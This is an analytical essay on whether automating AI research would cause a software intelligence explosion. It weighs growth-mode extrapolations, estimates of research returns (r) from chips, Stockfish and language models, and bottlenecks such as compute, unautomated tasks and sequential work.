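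Data on early populations can be very unreliable. Hanson used an estimate that half a million people were alive in about 750,000 BC, but Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that its own assumptions give nearly ten million. Hanson puts the population at the end of the hunting era at about four million, so with the corrected figure, the population would have fallen over hundreds of thousands of years in which he has it growing steadily. Roodman used another old guess for that period because he found nothing clearly better.

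Roodman tested whether errors like this matter by scaling the historical figures up and then down, changing the oldest by a factor of nearly three and the newest hardly at all. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050, which suggests that errors running in one direction matter little. The test does little to answer Garfinkel's question of whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. For many dates before 1500, Roodman had no estimate of world income per person, so he assumed that it rose with population. Some of the early points on the curve therefore depend partly on that assumption.

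In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rates rose in exact proportion to output, which would make p equal to 2. Any p above 1 leads to a singularity, so rejecting 2 doesn't rule one out. Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes, but he thought a series of exponential modes could also end in a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes arrives after a similar number of doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, the modes soon follow one another within days.

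Other economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a steady percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that it grows by a steady amount instead. For example, it might rise from 100 to 102 in one year and from 200 to 202 in a later one, which is half the percentage growth. The yearly increase became larger only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

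*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) is the most direct criticism of exponential extrapolation, because it tests forecasts. It reports that adding a constant amount gives useful long-term forecasts of productivity, while the exponential model doesn't. This doesn't directly contradict Hanson or Roodman, since world product can also grow through more workers and machines. But productivity is the part of growth most closely tied to better ideas, so it matters that higher productivity shows no sign of making productivity grow faster between the occasional steps.

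| How the forecaster describes the past | What follows for this century |
|---|---|
| Separate exponential modes | perhaps a jump to doubling times of weeks or months |
| One accelerating curve | growth without limit, with a median date of 2047 |
| A single industrial transition | no particular reason to expect another |
| Productivity rising by steady amounts | slower percentage growth until the next step, if there is one |

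These forecasts differ greatly, though they all rest on roughly the same history. Yudkowsky warned that a forecast depends heavily on the abstraction the forecaster chooses, and here that choice changes the result more than any plausible correction to the data would.

### How often technologies jump

World product adds together thousands of technologies, so it could grow smoothly even if many of them jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*, updated in 2020, examined 37 trends in individual technologies, such as the size of ships and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record for the longest bridge had been growing by a metre a year, a bridge that beat the trend by 100 metres would be a 100-year jump.

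The researchers found ten clear jumps in 37 trends, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons were one, because they were vastly more powerful than any earlier explosive of the same weight. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was another. An ordinary trend probably jumps less often than these figures suggest, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps and had asked people to suggest likely cases. Many of the trends also cover centuries, so a jump in any given decade is unlikely. Most of the jumps were sudden gains in level, whereas recursive self-improvement is supposed to raise the speed of later progress. A bridge can be far longer than expected, for example, without making the next bridge any easier to design.

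Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to expect AI to progress without such jumps in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that system will already speed up research and earn money. With many developers competing, nobody is likely to find a huge and easy gain that all the others have missed. Christiano also proposed a test, which is rare in this debate, by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

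We can apply a scaled version of Christiano's test to the industrial revolution. In Hanson's fit with four curves, world product doubled every 58 years from about 1730 and every 15 years from about 1900. The first doubling time is about four times the second, and several of the slower doublings came before the faster ones. The industrial revolution therefore counts as gradual by Christiano's standard, although by Hanson's it was one of the sharpest breaks in history. The records are too poor to apply the test to farming.

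In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano also explained how steady growth can look like a jump. Suppose a small automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. While it is tiny, nobody notices. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds around 5 percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. Hanson similarly thought that the next growth mode might be visible early as a small sector already growing at the new speed. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

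One reply to Christiano is that a slightly worse version may come first and still give no warning. Fermi's nuclear pile was only slightly worse with 56 layers than with 57, but the reaction died down with 56 and kept growing with 57. Likewise, an AI system might be slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement, while its successor is just strong enough.

This is a good reply to the assumption that similar systems must have similar effects, but it is less convincing about speed. Fermi's neutron count rose quickly because each round of splitting took a tiny fraction of a second. In the growth models, early growth is similar whether p is just below or just above the threshold of 1. A small improvement could cause a sudden break only if each pass around the loop were very short or the improvement changed p by a large amount. Christiano's argument is also weaker if developers keep their best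 systems for their own research, because the slightly worse version would then have little effect on world output.

### Has science already run the experiment?

The AI researcher François Chollet chose a different precedent in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that science is already a self-improving system. Discoveries lead to better instruments, mathematics and computers, which scientists use to discover more. Yet he saw no explosion. In his judgement, physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though far more people were working on it. He thought that obstacles grow along with the system, because later discoveries are harder and larger groups of researchers find it harder to keep up with one another.

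Chollet's example refutes the idea that any system with a feedback loop must explode. It also agrees with the evidence that research productivity falls over time. But his claim that progress was steady depends on how he measures it. The number of journals and world product both grew exponentially over the same period, and there is no agreed way to decide whether quantum mechanics was a bigger advance than the discovery of the structure of DNA.

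Yudkowsky's point about unchanged human brains is the obvious reply to Chollet. A discovery in physics also doesn't produce more physicists, who still take more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a better algorithm could immediately increase the number of AIs doing research. So the history of science is good evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it can't show what happens when each idea also adds researchers.

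Chollet could reply, as Tyler did to Yudkowsky, that a physicist with a computer is a better researcher than one without. That is true, so science has had some feedback of the relevant kind. With the help of a growing workforce, this feedback was strong enough to keep discoveries coming as they got harder. Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries can't show how much the tools and the workforce each contributed, which would have to be measured.

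### A forecast from the farming era

We can judge these comparisons fairly by applying Hanson's method to the time before the industrial revolution, when world product doubled every 909 years. The two earlier speed-ups, from brain growth to hunting and from hunting to farming, were about 150-fold and 250-fold. Assuming a similar speed-up, the method would have predicted that world product would soon double every four to six years. It actually came to double about every 15 years, so the prediction would have been too fast by a factor of three or four. Extending the farming trend would have given a rate sixty times too slow.

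The same method predicts the date badly. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have become the larger part of the economy around the year 3200. If farming had lasted for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the change would have come around 9700. Hanson's fit puts it at 2020. Even this test favors the method, because it uses growth rates that Hanson estimated with modern data.

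The estimated chance of another jump in growth depends on whether forecasters count by years or by doublings of world product. There have been two large accelerations in the last 12,000 years, which implies a chance of less than 2 per cent per century. Those two accelerations came within about 26 doublings, which implies a chance of roughly 8 per cent per doubling. At the recent pace of one doubling every 19 years, that gives about 35 per cent over the next hundred years. Counting by doublings makes more sense if growth itself brings on the next jump, as both Hanson and Kremer believed, but two jumps are far too few to confirm that. On either count, another sharp acceleration is possible, but forecasters can't use this record to predict when it would happen.

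## Whether research returns are high enough for self-sustaining acceleration

Chollet relied on his own judgment of how far physics had advanced in each half-century. Economists have tried to measure progress by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of the effort behind it. Their best-known finding is that ideas are getting harder to find. AI progress could still accelerate, because in the growth models that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly better AI would add researchers.

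### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If improving a product by 10 per cent a year once took a hundred researchers and now takes two hundred, research productivity has halved.

Nobody keeps a reliable count of everyone whose work improves a technology, so the researcher numbers in these calculations are partly notional. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a graduate in 1949 was very different from a graduate in 2015, and that this kind of spending may not be the right measure of research.

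In the most striking case, Moore's law, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining progress in crops and medicine also took ever more research effort. Across the US economy, the number of researchers grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while total factor productivity grew by only 1.41 per cent. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that found falling research productivity outside the United States too.

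A research team of constant size would therefore make slower and slower progress. If the chip industry had only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each as productive as today's, the next doubling would take more than 36 years instead of two. This finding can be read as a refutation of the intelligence explosion, because a self-improving AI would presumably run out of easy improvements in the same way.

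### The chip ratio

This reading does not account for a workforce of AI researchers, which would itself double with each doubling of efficiency. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on whether r, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort, is above 1.

Chip density doubled about 21 times in a little over forty years, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. The table gives the same calculation in annual rates, using the 35 per cent growth rate for Moore's law from the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). That rate assumes continuous compounding.

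| | Moore's law | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 35% | 1.41% |
| Growth of research effort per year | about 7% | 5.15% |
| r | about 5 | about 0.27 |
| Researchers needed for the next doubling | about 15% more | nearly 13 times as many |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r was almost twenty times higher in chips. We therefore can't tell from falling research productivity alone whether a feedback loop would accelerate.

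We can also apply the chip figures to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about researchers who run on their own chips, in which the doublings added up to 4 years. If each doubling takes 15 per cent more thinking than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.15, 0.66 years and so on, which adds up to about 4.7 years. On these figures, the growing difficulty of finding ideas delays the explosion by only about 0.7 years. The result depends more on the assumptions that researchers don't duplicate one another's work and that factories speed up along with them.

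There are good reasons to doubt an r of 5. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Replacing the engineers with AI would add labour but not laboratories, so the returns to extra labour alone should be lower. Erdil and colleagues also cite critics who found that reasonable changes to the definition of chip research alter the results.

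The low figure for the whole economy is uncertain too. US productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, so it is hard to tell whether the growth in researchers caused the growth in productivity. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three unrelated observations. They couldn't rule out that the extra researchers had no effect on productivity.

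If the researchers did matter, r for the whole economy was probably between about 0.25 and 0.32, far too low for self-sustaining acceleration. But an AI laboratory doesn't need to speed up research on crops or cancer to improve its own algorithms, so the returns to software research are more relevant.

### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers have published ratings of its playing strength since 2013, and Erdil and colleagues used these to work out how much less computing each version needs to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day.

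Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 per cent a year and its testing by about 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above 1. But when Erdil and his co-authors fitted Jones's formula to all 255 measurements, they estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

The simple division can go wrong because it assumes that progress and effort have settled into steady growth. A young project may improve quickly for years without added effort, and those gains would show up in the division as high returns. The more careful estimate is below 1, though not by enough to rule out acceleration. It also measures the returns to running more tests, which may differ from the returns to having more people or AIs come up with ideas to test.

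For four other fields, Erdil and his co-authors had data only on the average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in each field. Two of the fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error), are part of machine learning. The other two are older kinds of software. SAT solvers look for a way to make a long logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

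| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | r by simple division | Median r, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

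The doubling times for authors follow from the other figures. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means how little practice a system needs, not how little computation it uses.

The last column comes from a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The starting range was wide, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 37. Even a single observation narrowed it a great deal, but one observation isn't enough to test whether Jones's formula describes the field correctly.

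Some of the observations are also very rough. Erdil and his co-authors got the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. I don't put much weight on the resulting estimate of 3.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies on the same computer vision estimate of 1.4 and concludes that r is probably above 1. It also surveys how fast AI software has improved. The training efficiency of large language models doubled about every 8 months by one estimate, and the cost of running them halved about every 3.6 months by another. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months for both training and running efficiency.

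Eth and Davidson's conclusion doesn't independently confirm the earlier work, and neither do some later forecasts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that it and their paper both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

The most relevant estimates are in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They again used the Bayesian method, measured effort by counting published papers, and added language models. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90 per cent intervals as about 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

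### A different measure of effort

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort at OpenAI directly from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms for language models became about three times as efficient each year. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third.

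On these figures, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. By this measure, AI progress would gradually slow down under full automation, whereas the paper counts had suggested it would accelerate.

The result is just as sensitive to how we measure progress. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Combined with OpenAI's growth in effort, that would raise r to about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every nine months, which would lower r to about 0.8. We can't simply average these measurements because they cover different periods and kinds of progress, but a forecaster's choice between them largely determines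 whether r is above 1.

### How r becomes a forecast of 1.5 years

Chan and colleagues turned the central estimates from the paper counts into a forecast of how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their calculation goes like this:

1. Average the estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
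3. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today on their estimate, the nine doublings take 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … ≈ 17 months.

After about 1.5 years, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year. This calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows research.

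The arithmetic is right, but 1.40 is a strange starting value for λ. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, whereas most economists expect extra researchers to get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still reliable, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β instead.

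To see how much this matters, we can keep r at about 1.39, as in the calculation, and change λ.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Efficiency gain needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | about 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | about 37 months | nearly a millionfold |

All three rows fit the estimated ratio equally well. With a λ of 0.6, progress still accelerates, but it takes about three years to become ten times faster. By then, an AI researcher would have to run on about a millionth of the computing power it needed at first, and nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much.

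The times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took nine months, as the GPT-2 figure suggests, every time in the table would double. But the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from having millions of AI researchers. Such a jump could make the real acceleration much faster than any row in the table.

The forecast does not predict when full automation will happen, and at the lower end of the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, progress would fade instead of speeding up. It is most useful as a description of what the central estimates imply.

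### Missing effort

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data, such as a count of language papers that leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, the design behind most modern language models, use "residual connections", which draw heavily on earlier work in computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper would include a great deal of research that never helped a language model.

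The estimate of r depends on how fast research effort grew, not on its size, so missing some of the effort doesn't necessarily bias it. The estimate stays the same if the missing research grew at the same rate as the counted research, but is too low if the missing research grew more slowly. Ho and Whitfill think the OpenAI estimate is likely too low for this reason, because universities have probably added staff and compute more slowly than AI companies have. Correcting for this could easily raise the estimate from 0.96 to above 1, unless ideas from universities rarely work at the scale of the largest models.

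Bloom and his co-authors ran into the same problem when they considered studying the price of light. Cheaper light came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out which research to count, so they left the case out. AI companies have to decide which research to count if they want to know whether their own progress will accelerate.

### Crediting researchers for extra compute

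A more serious objection is that the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together. If a laboratory doubles its staff and gives everyone twice as many chips, it may credit the new staff with some discoveries that came from the extra chips. After full automation, better algorithms would add AI researchers without adding chips, so estimates based on past progress could overstate the returns to labour.

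Some algorithmic improvements may depend on extra compute. Transformers save a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower when compute grows slowly or not at all.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much lower research returns would be if compute stayed fixed. They use a standard formula that attributes two-thirds of the effect of research effort to compute and one-third to labour. Counting only labour's third lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, all of which would be too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

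The need for compute to run experiments is the strongest reason to doubt the optimistic estimates, though how far it should lower them depends on a formula that nobody has tested under these conditions. AI researchers might learn to get more from small experiments, or software progress might reduce the compute each experiment needs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can replace compute in this way.

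### Better researchers or more of them

All these forecasts also assume that doubling efficiency doubles the useful AI workforce. That is reasonable if the improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI system. But the estimates of r mostly measure training efficiency, and halving the compute needed to train a system doesn't let you run twice as many copies. You could use the saved compute to train a better system, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a better system is worth.

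If each doubling of training efficiency made the AI workforce only 50 per cent more productive, self-sustaining acceleration would need an r of at least 1.7. The estimate of 1.4 for computer vision would be too low, but Ho and Whitfill's highest central value would still be enough.

The error could also go the other way, if a few much better systems are worth more than any number of weaker ones. Forethought argues that new abilities have mattered more than efficiency in making AI useful. It adds that the usual measurements leave out improvements made after initial training, such as better prompts and tools, and that these can help more than a fivefold increase in training compute on some tasks.

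But we can't just add these benefits to the existing estimates. If the aim is smarter systems, progress has to be measured by how much smarter they have become. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence may have grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would make r lower. Smarter researchers could still make up for this, but we can't tell from the present data whether they would.

### Will the returns last?

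Past returns may not continue, since r must fall below 1 at some point as algorithms approach physical and computational limits. But this can take a long time. Returns on chip research stayed high for about 21 doublings, a gain of roughly two millionfold. If the same happened with AI algorithms, progress could speed up enormously before it slowed.

But the chip industry achieved this by adding only about 7 per cent more researchers a year. Jones's formula puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries can only be made after earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve. Trammell's model is more realistic in this respect but harder to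 estimate from the available data.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. One experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find. If teams with much less compute did nearly as well, it would be a mistake to cut the estimates of r by two-thirds. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in large ones. Few organisations could do this at the largest scale, because it would take a training run as big as those the leading companies use for their best models.

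## Whether compute, unautomated tasks or elapsed time would set the pace

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments would need a lot of compute because some algorithms show their benefits only in very large training runs. This need for compute is also a reason to doubt that a software feedback loop would keep accelerating, even with r well above 1. Better algorithms give a laboratory more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. People may still have to do some tasks, and some results will take time however many researchers the laboratory has.

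### More researchers, the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has a hundred researchers and enough chips to run a hundred experiments a week. It then replaces the researchers with 100,000 AI researchers but buys no more chips. If the AI researchers can work out which experiments are worth running, or learn as much from much smaller ones, research speeds up a great deal. If every idea needs its own full-sized experiment, nearly all the AI researchers spend the week waiting for chips.

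Economists call labour and compute *substitutes* in the first case and *complements* in the second. The *elasticity of substitution* measures where a laboratory lies between the extremes. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

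The table shows how much research effort rises when a laboratory adds labour but keeps its compute constant. It uses a standard formula that initially gives labour and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | A thousand times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 times the effort | 266 | about 250,000 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
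| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of extra researchers can double the research effort. With an elasticity of 1, extra researchers always increase it, but less than proportionally. Ho and Whitfill assumed this middle case when they cut their estimates of r by two-thirds.

Whitfill and Wu worked out the condition for explosive growth in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual test applies and r has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. If it is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

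### What laboratories did as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could check how far the laboratories shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

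They then repeated the calculation using a different measure of compute. A laboratory may learn little from a fixed amount of compute once its best models have outgrown it, so they counted the experiments it could run at close to the size of its largest training run. If the price of compute halves while the largest run becomes ten times bigger, each of these experiments costs five times as much. On this measure, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, but laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

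The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. This is true even if experiments can be a fixed fraction of full size. If researchers can always learn what they need at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still stays constant when the stock of chips does. To avoid this limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests.

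Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

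The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave similar results, but a different price calculation lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. This isn't a good argument for the second version, because they calculated research compute from training compute, which almost guarantees a change.

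### Gains that grow with the training run

Studies of the algorithms themselves provide better evidence on this point. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that improved algorithms had made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which improvements were responsible.

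Researchers started with a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern design was about 22 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network transformers replaced, but a direct comparison gave only about 8 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers hadn't tested, the estimated total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

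Most of the missing progress appeared when they compared the designs at different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, reaching roughly 77-fold at 2017 levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels. They estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and the later correction of the balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the doublings in efficiency. Ho and his co-authors had credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent of the progress.

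This matters for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who discovers nothing new, but trains the same kind of transformer on more compute each year, would appear to improve its algorithms by about 63 per cent a year if the baseline is an LSTM. There would be no improvement if the baseline is an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress would stop if compute stopped growing, which supports Chan and colleagues' expectation that r would then be lower.

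The finding is also evidence against the idea that AI researchers could rely on small experiments. Someone who tested the transformer only in tiny training runs would have seen a useful improvement, but not one equivalent to having hundreds of times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory that relied on small tests would reject these algorithms.

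But their figures for 2023 are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), tiny by current standards. They also had little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs to guide them, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering, which have driven much of the progress since 2023. A software explosion would also start with the enormous stock of chips that leading laboratories already own. If compute stayed fixed, the laboratories could make no further gains from scaling, but they could still discover another design that works well at today's scale.

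### The slowest essential task

Even with unlimited chips, research could stall on whatever AI systems still can't do. Charles Jones, whose formula underlies most of the growth models, makes this argument about the whole economy. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a personal computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers can do matrix calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls such tasks *weak links*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His working paper, also titled *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

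We can see why by imagining a laboratory whose research consists of a hundred essential and equally demanding tasks. AI systems automate ninety of the tasks, doing them instantly and for free. The staff move to the other ten, which now get ten times as much attention, so research goes ten times faster. After that, no improvement in the AI's work on its ninety tasks makes research any faster.

The middle column of the next table extends this example. The right-hand column uses Tadepalli's assumption that tasks are imperfect complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them, so a laboratory can partly make up for doing too little of one task by doing more of another. Both columns assume unlimited AI labour.

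| Share of tasks AI can do | Fastest possible research, if tasks can't replace one another | Fastest possible research, at an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast | about 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

In the middle column, automating the first half of the tasks only doubles the pace, and going from 98 to 99 per cent also doubles it. This is Jones's point about the vast majority of weak links. But these figures depend on the tasks being strictly essential. The right-hand column shows that even a modest ability to work around a missing task raises the limit enormously.

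Tasks that have not been automated could delay explosive growth in the whole economy for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, but the tasks left to people increasingly limit that growth. According to a summary by Markus’ Academy, a series of online talks at Princeton, Jones and Tonetti's simulations allow explosive growth, but only after about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result from the same project in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040.

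Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed list of tasks. The objection is reasonable, because new technology often makes a task unnecessary instead of automating it. Electric street lighting, for example, didn't need a machine that could climb a ladder and light a gas lamp. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, whereas Jones and Tonetti, who describe their figures as preliminary, reach 13 per cent in their fastest scenario.

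AI research also wouldn't necessarily face the same delays. An economy has to build houses and care for patients, while most of the work of improving an algorithm happens on a computer. AI research may therefore have fewer weak links, or at least different ones.

### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Davidson and colleagues accept that unautomated tasks slow research down, but argue that growth can still be explosive if automation advances fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, the human share of tasks must shrink quickly but need not reach zero, so the existence of unautomated tasks doesn't settle the dispute. Jones's argument requires the last few tasks to stay unautomated for a long time, while Davidson and colleagues need them to be automated at least as quickly as the early ones were.

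Tadepalli tried to measure which is happening by combining METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, with data on how long tasks take people. Tadepalli assumed that each doubling of the time horizon removes the same proportion of the remaining human tasks. The method estimates two returns to research effort, one for widening the range of tasks AI can do and one for doing them with less compute. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both exceed 1.

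The estimate for the first was 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and for the second 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Growth exploded in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of them, which suggests that unautomated tasks are the smaller obstacle.

That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption about long tasks. Some tasks, such as deciding which research direction to fund, may stay with people because nobody can say what a good result looks like. A system that can work for a month instead of a week may be no better at them. These are the tasks Jones has in mind. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the chance of an explosion is lower than 49 per cent if experiments are a bottleneck.

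### Work that has to happen in order

A laboratory that has all the chips it wants and no longer needs people could still have trouble using all its AI researchers at once, a limit that Jones's formula leaves out. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives two reasons to expect this limit in AI research.

Some steps in training an AI system depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but each experiment still has to run to completion. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid working on the same ideas.

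Laboratories can get better at doing research in parallel, for example by building software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology and distinguishes three outcomes. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being developed, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may make growth permanently faster without making it accelerate.

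AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with identical knowledge and read one another's notes without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. One way to do so would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and deadline, and see when extra agents stop helping.

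### A minimum time for each pass

Ord asks what happens if each pass around the feedback loop takes time, regardless of how much the researchers achieve during it. The basic growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a new AI system has to exist before it can help make its successor.

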